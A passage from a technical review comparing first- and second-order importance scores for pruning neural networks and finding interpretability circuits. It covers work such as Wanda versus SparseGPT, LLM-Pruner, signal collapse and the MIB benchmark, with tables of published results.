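| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid took 46% less time than edge pruning and found a circuit of almost the same quality. It also kept four S-inhibition heads, some of which first-order scores alone discarded at this size. These heads score low individually because they work through other heads, so only a generous cutoff leaves them for the search to evaluate. The evidence comes from one task and one small model, and Gu and colleagues had not tuned the cutoff.

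*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) filters attention heads without derivatives. One score multiplies the size of a head's weights by the size of its activations. Another uses the difference between the clean and corrupted activations instead, which favours heads that respond to the task. *APP* keeps every head that either score selects and removes the rest, which is 56% of heads on average. It then runs path patching on the remaining heads to measure their effects along chosen routes through the model.

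The filters alone did not find small circuits. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 small, path patching reached about 75% of the model's performance with 5 heads, while the task-sensitive filter needed 38. Andersen and colleagues attribute this gap to pruning scores that don't account for interactions between heads.

Across four models and five tasks, filtering before path patching cut the computation by 60% to 93%. The resulting circuits retained 70% of the full model's performance on average, compared with 76% for circuits found by path patching without a filter. They contained about 64% of the heads that the unfiltered search found.

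The later search never tests the units a filter removed, so it can't correct the filter's mistakes. A lenient cutoff keeps units with small scores, such as the S-inhibition heads, but not units with scores of exactly zero. In the backup example, a first-order filter on the clean run would discard both units.

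## Whether better estimates choose better units

A filter or a pruning score only has to keep the right units. A more accurate estimate is therefore worth its extra computation only if it changes which units are kept and the new selection works better. Many second-order pruning methods also adjust the remaining weights, so when one of them does better in a comparison, the selection may not be the only reason.

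### Both orders against measured importance

Molchanov and colleagues compared first-order and second-order scores in 2019. They defined a channel's importance as the squared change in loss after its removal. Their first-order score is the squared slope of the loss with respect to the channel's gate, and their second-order score adds the gate's own curvature term before squaring. The table gives each score's rank correlation with measured importance in a ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network consists mostly of two-layer blocks.

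| Score | First layer of a block | Second layer of a block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.955 | 0.811 | 0.924 |
| Slope and curvature | 0.968 | 0.849 | 0.957 |
| Curvature only (Optimal Brain Damage) | 0.855 | 0.707 | 0.901 |
| Weight size | 0.660 | 0.677 | 0.861 |

Adding curvature to the slope raised the correlation by 0.01 to 0.04. The position of the gate mattered far more. The gates in the table come after batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. With the gate before normalisation, the correlation for the first layers fell to 0.275 for the slope alone and 0.376 for the slope and curvature together. This is probably because normalisation undoes any shrinking of a channel short of removing it. Every derivative with respect to such a gate is therefore close to zero, so the second derivative can't make up for the first.

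When ResNet-18 was pruned without retraining, adding curvature gave somewhat better results than the slope alone. On a smaller network, pruning by either score removed nearly as many channels as pruning by measured importance before the loss crossed a set limit. Updating the scores made a clear difference, and even measured importance did much worse on ResNet-18 when it was computed only once, at the start. On ResNet-101, a larger network, deleting 10,000 channels in a single step and then retraining gave an error of 25.3%, compared with 24.6% for gradual deletion with updated scores.

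They concluded that the first- and second-order estimates were comparable, and used only the first-order one on ImageNet, where the Hessian didn't fit in memory. The first-order estimate's rank correlation with measured importance in ResNet-101 was 0.965, so a better estimate could improve the ranking only slightly.

### The same gradients, averaged or squared

Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, compared first-order and second-order scores by removing whole heads and feed-forward neurons from LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, about 20% of the weights. Their first-order score for a weight is the absolute value of the weight times its average gradient. Their second-order score, the Fisher approximation to Optimal Brain Damage, multiplies the weight by its gradient on each example, squares the result, and sums over examples. A unit's score is the sum of its weights' scores. Both scores use the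 same gradients, computed on only ten short texts.

The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering tasks before and after about three hours of retraining with small add-on matrices. The unpruned models scored 63.25% and 62.78%.

| Score | LLaMA, before | LLaMA, after | Vicuna, before | Vicuna, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 56.69 | 59.23 | 56.25 | 57.71 |
| Second-order | 56.82 | 60.07 | 56.83 | 57.78 |
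| First-order, summed over each weight matrix before taking the absolute value | 53.25 | 57.23 | 52.81 | 56.64 |
| Random | 52.69 | | 52.18 | |
| Weight size | 42.65 | | 40.41 | |

The second-order score was ahead every time, but by less than one point. On WikiText-2, the first-order score gave slightly better perplexity for LLaMA before retraining, at 19.09 against 19.77. It mattered more whether the absolute value was taken for each weight or after summing over each matrix, and the better choice depended on the model. In ChatGLM-6B with 10% of the weights removed, the weight-by-weight first-order score gave an accuracy of 36.45%, well below the 45.24% for random removal, while summing over each matrix first gave 46.16%.

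In LLaMA-13B, retraining closed most of the accuracy gap between choosing units by the first-order score and choosing them by weight size. The first-order score gave 61.79% before retraining and 64.02% after, while weight size gave 51.08% before and 62.12% after. Weight size was six points worse than random removal before retraining but two points better after it, so accuracy straight after pruning was a poor guide to the final result.

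The order of the derivative made a larger difference when pruning attention heads without retraining, but neither order was consistently better. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) removed heads from five language models and left all other weights unchanged. Their first-order score sums $|w\,g|$ over a head's weights. Their second-order score, adapted from SparseGPT, sums $w^2$ times the diagonal of the layer-wise Hessian. The table gives the perplexity for four of the models.

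| Model | First-order, 25% of heads removed | Hessian diagonal, 25% | First-order, 50% | Hessian diagonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 11.8 | 113.4 | 64.7 | 4,730 |
| RoBERTa-large | 81.8 | 10.3 | 13,485 | 42.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 17.7 | 344.6 | 47.9 | 1,870 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.3 | 430.8 | 54.1 | 871.8 |

The first-order score was much better on three models and much worse on RoBERTa-large. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each result comes from a single run. For example, pruning 12.5% of Mistral's heads by the first-order score gave a perplexity of 93.6, but pruning 25% gave only 13.3.

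The comparison also doesn't isolate the order of the derivative, because the Hessian here is of the layer's output and the gradient is of the loss. Scoring a head by adding up its weights also requires choosing whether to square the terms first. Another score in the comparison uses the same weights and input sizes as the Hessian diagonal but doesn't square them before adding. With half the heads removed from RoBERTa-base, it gave a perplexity of 103.8, compared with 4,730 for the Hessian diagonal. On OPT-6.7B, the fifth model, the best score at every pruning level used the sizes of the weights and no data.

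### Choosing weights and adjusting the rest

SparseGPT both selects weights and adjusts the remaining ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Wanda that only selects. For the weight $w_{ij}$ from input $j$ to output $i$, the two scores are

$$S_{ij}^{\text{SparseGPT}} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\big[(X^{\mathsf T}X+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}}, \qquad S_{ij}^{\text{Wanda}} = |w_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert$$

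where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all tokens and $\lambda$ is the damping. If we set $\lambda$ to zero and drop the cross terms in $X^{\mathsf T}X$, the first score becomes $w_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert^2$, the square of the second. Within a layer, Wanda therefore relates to SparseGPT as Optimal Brain Damage relates to Optimal Brain Surgeon. Neither score uses the gradient of the model's loss.

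Wanda performed about as well as SparseGPT when both removed half the weights. On LLaMA-7B, WikiText perplexity was 7.26 with Wanda and 7.22 with SparseGPT. On LLaMA-65B, it was 4.57 with both. Computing the scores for LLaMA-7B took about half a second with Wanda and 203 seconds with SparseGPT.

To find out where SparseGPT's performance came from, Sun and colleagues switched off its adjustments and tried each score with different comparison groups. A comparison group is the set of weights that compete with each other for deletion. These are the perplexities for LLaMA-7B:

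| Score, without adjustment | Whole layer | Blocks of 128 inputs (SparseGPT's default) | Each output neuron (Wanda's default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 17.29 | 16.82 | 13.41 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 8.12 | 7.26 |
| SparseGPT | 7.91 | 8.02 | 7.41 |

Including the cross terms in the score changed the perplexity by at most 0.15, and raised it in the last column. Changing the comparison group had a larger effect, up to 0.86 for Wanda. With SparseGPT's default groups, adjusting the remaining weights lowered its perplexity by 0.80, from 8.02 to 7.22. Part of that improvement may come from better selection, because SparseGPT chooses which later weights to delete after adjusting for earlier deletions.

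Adjusting the remaining weights helped most when the weights to remove had been chosen badly or when a large share had been removed. With half the weights gone, adjustment lowered the perplexity of pruning by weight size from 17.59 to 12.56 but didn't improve Wanda's. With 70% gone, it lowered Wanda's perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, still far worse than the unpruned model's 5.68. Retraining all the remaining weights after Wanda had removed half lowered perplexity from 7.26 to 5.98, a much larger gain than any second-order method of choosing weights produced.

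Information about the loss seems to improve the selection. *TriSP* reports that GBLM-Pruner, which adds a gradient term to Wanda's score, outperformed Wanda and SparseGPT on LLaMA-2-7B with half the weights removed.

Adjusting the remaining weights also helps when removing whole neurons. In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) rank feed-forward neurons only by the size of their activations, then refit the outgoing weights of the surviving neurons by least squares to keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original. When they left out the refitting on two Qwen3 models, perplexity rose considerably, especially when they removed most of the model.

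### Signal collapse

Even the benefit of adjustment may have little to do with the Hessian. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) tested selection and adjustment separately in three second-order methods, WoodFisher, CBS and CHITA. On MobileNet, a small image network, selecting weights with these methods without adjusting the others gave at most two percentage points more accuracy than deleting the smallest weights. Random deletion did far worse. Deleting the smallest weights and then making the Hessian-based adjustments gave about the same accuracy as the full second-order methods.

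They trace most of the lost accuracy to the way pruning weakens the signal. Each neuron adds up fewer inputs, so its activity varies less from one image to the next. Batch normalisation doesn't correct this, because after training it divides by a stored value measured on the unpruned network. The variance therefore shrinks further at each layer. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance it receives, only $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%, is left at the end. A ResNet-20 with 90% of its weights removed assigned more than 99.4% of its test images to the same class.

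Their remedy, REFLOW, runs 6,400 training images through the pruned network and replaces the stored means and variances. It changes no weights and needs no derivatives. The table gives test accuracy after pruning in one step.

| Method | MobileNet, 80% of weights removed | ResNet-20, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 0.11% | 11.79% |
| WoodFisher | 0.24% | 11.49% |
| CBS | 16.38% | 13.68% |
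| CHITA | 29.78% | 15.60% |
| Smallest weights, then REFLOW | 43.37% | 49.16% |

On ResNet-20, Saikumar and Varghese also applied REFLOW after CHITA's selection, with and without CHITA's adjustments, and the results were similar to those from removing the smallest weights. The network's collapse therefore can't fully explain why CHITA's selection made little difference there. CHITA had selected almost the same weights, so the experiment shows that this second-order ranking added little, not that the choice of weights is unimportant.

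The explanation also depends on stored normalisation statistics. Current language models compute these statistics separately for each input, so they don't have this mismatch. In LLaMA-7B, choosing weights by Wanda instead of by size lowered perplexity from 17.29 to 7.26, and much of that gain came from the choice of weights alone.

### Replacing a unit instead of deleting it

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, applies second derivatives to a broader question: which units can we replace with something simpler? The replacement is either a constant or a linear function of the units that remain. One can fold either into the next layer's weights and biases, which leaves a smaller ordinary network. If $\delta$ is the change in the activations of the replaced units, the predicted damage is the average over examples of

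$$g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$$

For one unit with activation $a_s$, slope $g_s$ and curvature $h_s$ on example $s$, the constant that minimises this is

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s\,a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

If every slope is zero and every curvature is the same, $c^*$ is the unit's mean activation and the damage is proportional to the variance of its activation. This special case is variance-based pruning, an existing method. If the metric is instead the squared change in the logits and the unit feeds them directly, the score is the variance times the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights. Asiaee calls this the logit-distortion score.

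Rescaling a unit can change its variance without changing its logit-distortion score. Suppose a unit's activation has a variance of 1 and its outgoing weights have size 2. Multiplying the activation by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output, but it raises the variance to 100. The logit-distortion score stays at 4, because $1\times 2^2 = 100\times 0.2^2 = 4$.

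Asiaee rescaled the 256 units in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and used each score to choose 128 units to keep, both before and after rescaling. The overlap between the two sets, which is the number of units in both divided by the number in either, was 1.0 for the logit-distortion score, 0.35 for variance and 0.36 for weight size. Two random sets of 128 units overlap by about 0.33, so the variance ranking depended almost entirely on an arbitrary choice of scale.

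The rescaling argument counts against variance and weight size, but it doesn't show that second derivatives are better than first. Rescaling leaves Skeletonization's product $o\,\partial E/\partial o$ unchanged, because the output grows by the same factor as the slope shrinks. It leaves the saliency $\tfrac12 h w^2$ unchanged for the same reason.

Asiaee also tested whether the reduced network works the same way as the original. An interchange test runs both networks on one input, replaces the activations of some retained units with their activations from another input, and checks whether the two networks predict the same class. The table shows how often they agreed for the small classifier, without retraining.

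| Score | 75% of units kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit distortion | 0.858 | 0.675 | 0.483 |
| Variance | 0.850 | 0.666 | 0.456 |
| Slope and curvature of the loss | 0.720 | 0.582 | 0.455 |
| Random | 0.723 | 0.538 | 0.378 |

The score with the most information about the loss was no better than random choice when 75% of the units were kept. It fits each unit's constant as if the other units were still there, and the figures in the table already include a correction that refits the constants together. In blocks of 32 units from this layer, Asiaee's ratio for measuring the Hessian's cross terms averaged 0.849, so a score that ignores those terms leaves out a great deal. Recomputing the scores as units were removed raised agreement from 0.584 to 0.614 when 50% of the units were kept.

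In another experiment, retraining removed nearly all these differences. Asiaee pruned the feed-forward units in the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer that classified photographs into 100 classes with 84.62% accuracy. After ten passes through the training data, all six methods were within 0.7 points of that accuracy at every level of pruning. Random choice had the highest accuracy, 85.30% with a quarter of the units left. The test was easy, since random pruning had hardly lowered accuracy even before retraining. But replacing units with linear functions had cut accuracy to between 2.6% and 4.4%, and retraining reversed that loss too.

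### Circuits on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods with four tasks and five models. In its circuit track, each method ranks the model's parts or connections, and the benchmark tests circuits of many sizes from that ranking, so that a method isn't judged only at a size that happens to suit it. One measure rewards circuits that keep task performance high, and another rewards circuits that stay close to the full model's behaviour.

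Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best. Mask optimisation trains gates on the whole circuit, as edge pruning does. Attribution and mask optimisation both use first derivatives, and the better methods compute them at more than one setting of the network rather than adding a Hessian at a single setting.

Later entries also obtain their scores in new ways, but still without second derivatives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced integrated gradients with RelP's modified backward pass on Llama 3.1 and found that it worked well for connections between large parts as well as for single neurons. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains its scores, and in September 2026 it ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard for connections, which uses a secret test set. It also extends the tasks to neurons and learned features at single token positions.

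Small differences in procedure can make such comparisons misleading. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that edge attribution patching takes its gradient on the original prompt, while its averaged-gradient version with one step takes it on the corrupted prompt, even though the two methods sound identical.

### Selections that change with the prompt

A ranking can score well on average and still depend heavily on the prompts used to compute it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well in a competition on the benchmark. One combined the scores of several methods, and the other discarded parts whose contributions were unstable.

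To see why the second strategy helps, suppose that two connections have these exact effects on four prompts:

| Connection | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.15 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

P has the higher average, but a researcher who happened to use only prompts 2 and 4 would get −0.55 for it. Q scores about the same on any selection of prompts, so a filter for stability keeps Q and drops P. More accurate derivatives wouldn't help, because the numbers in the table are already exact. The effect itself varies from prompt to prompt, and the only way to find out which connections matter in general is to test more prompts.

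Wu and Barez's circuits for single questions and Mishra's rankings of single neurons were unstable in a similar way. A second-order correction that removes a few percent of estimation error makes little difference to a ranking that changes this much with the data.

### Why the two fields reach different verdicts

In pruning, many selections of units work equally well, and it doesn't matter which of them the original network relied on. Retraining then lets the remaining units take over what the deleted ones did. This is why random deletion matched ranked deletion after retraining in Llama-3.2-1B and DeiT-Tiny. Researchers who retrain therefore have little reason to compute a better ranking. A better ranking helps more when they can't retrain, though adjusting the remaining weights often helps as much.

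Interpretability researchers can't use either remedy, because both change the network they are studying. In the two-gate network, deleting either unit is fine for compression, since the other can be retrained to produce the whole output. But even if the retrained network succeeds, the surviving unit didn't produce the output alone in the original network.
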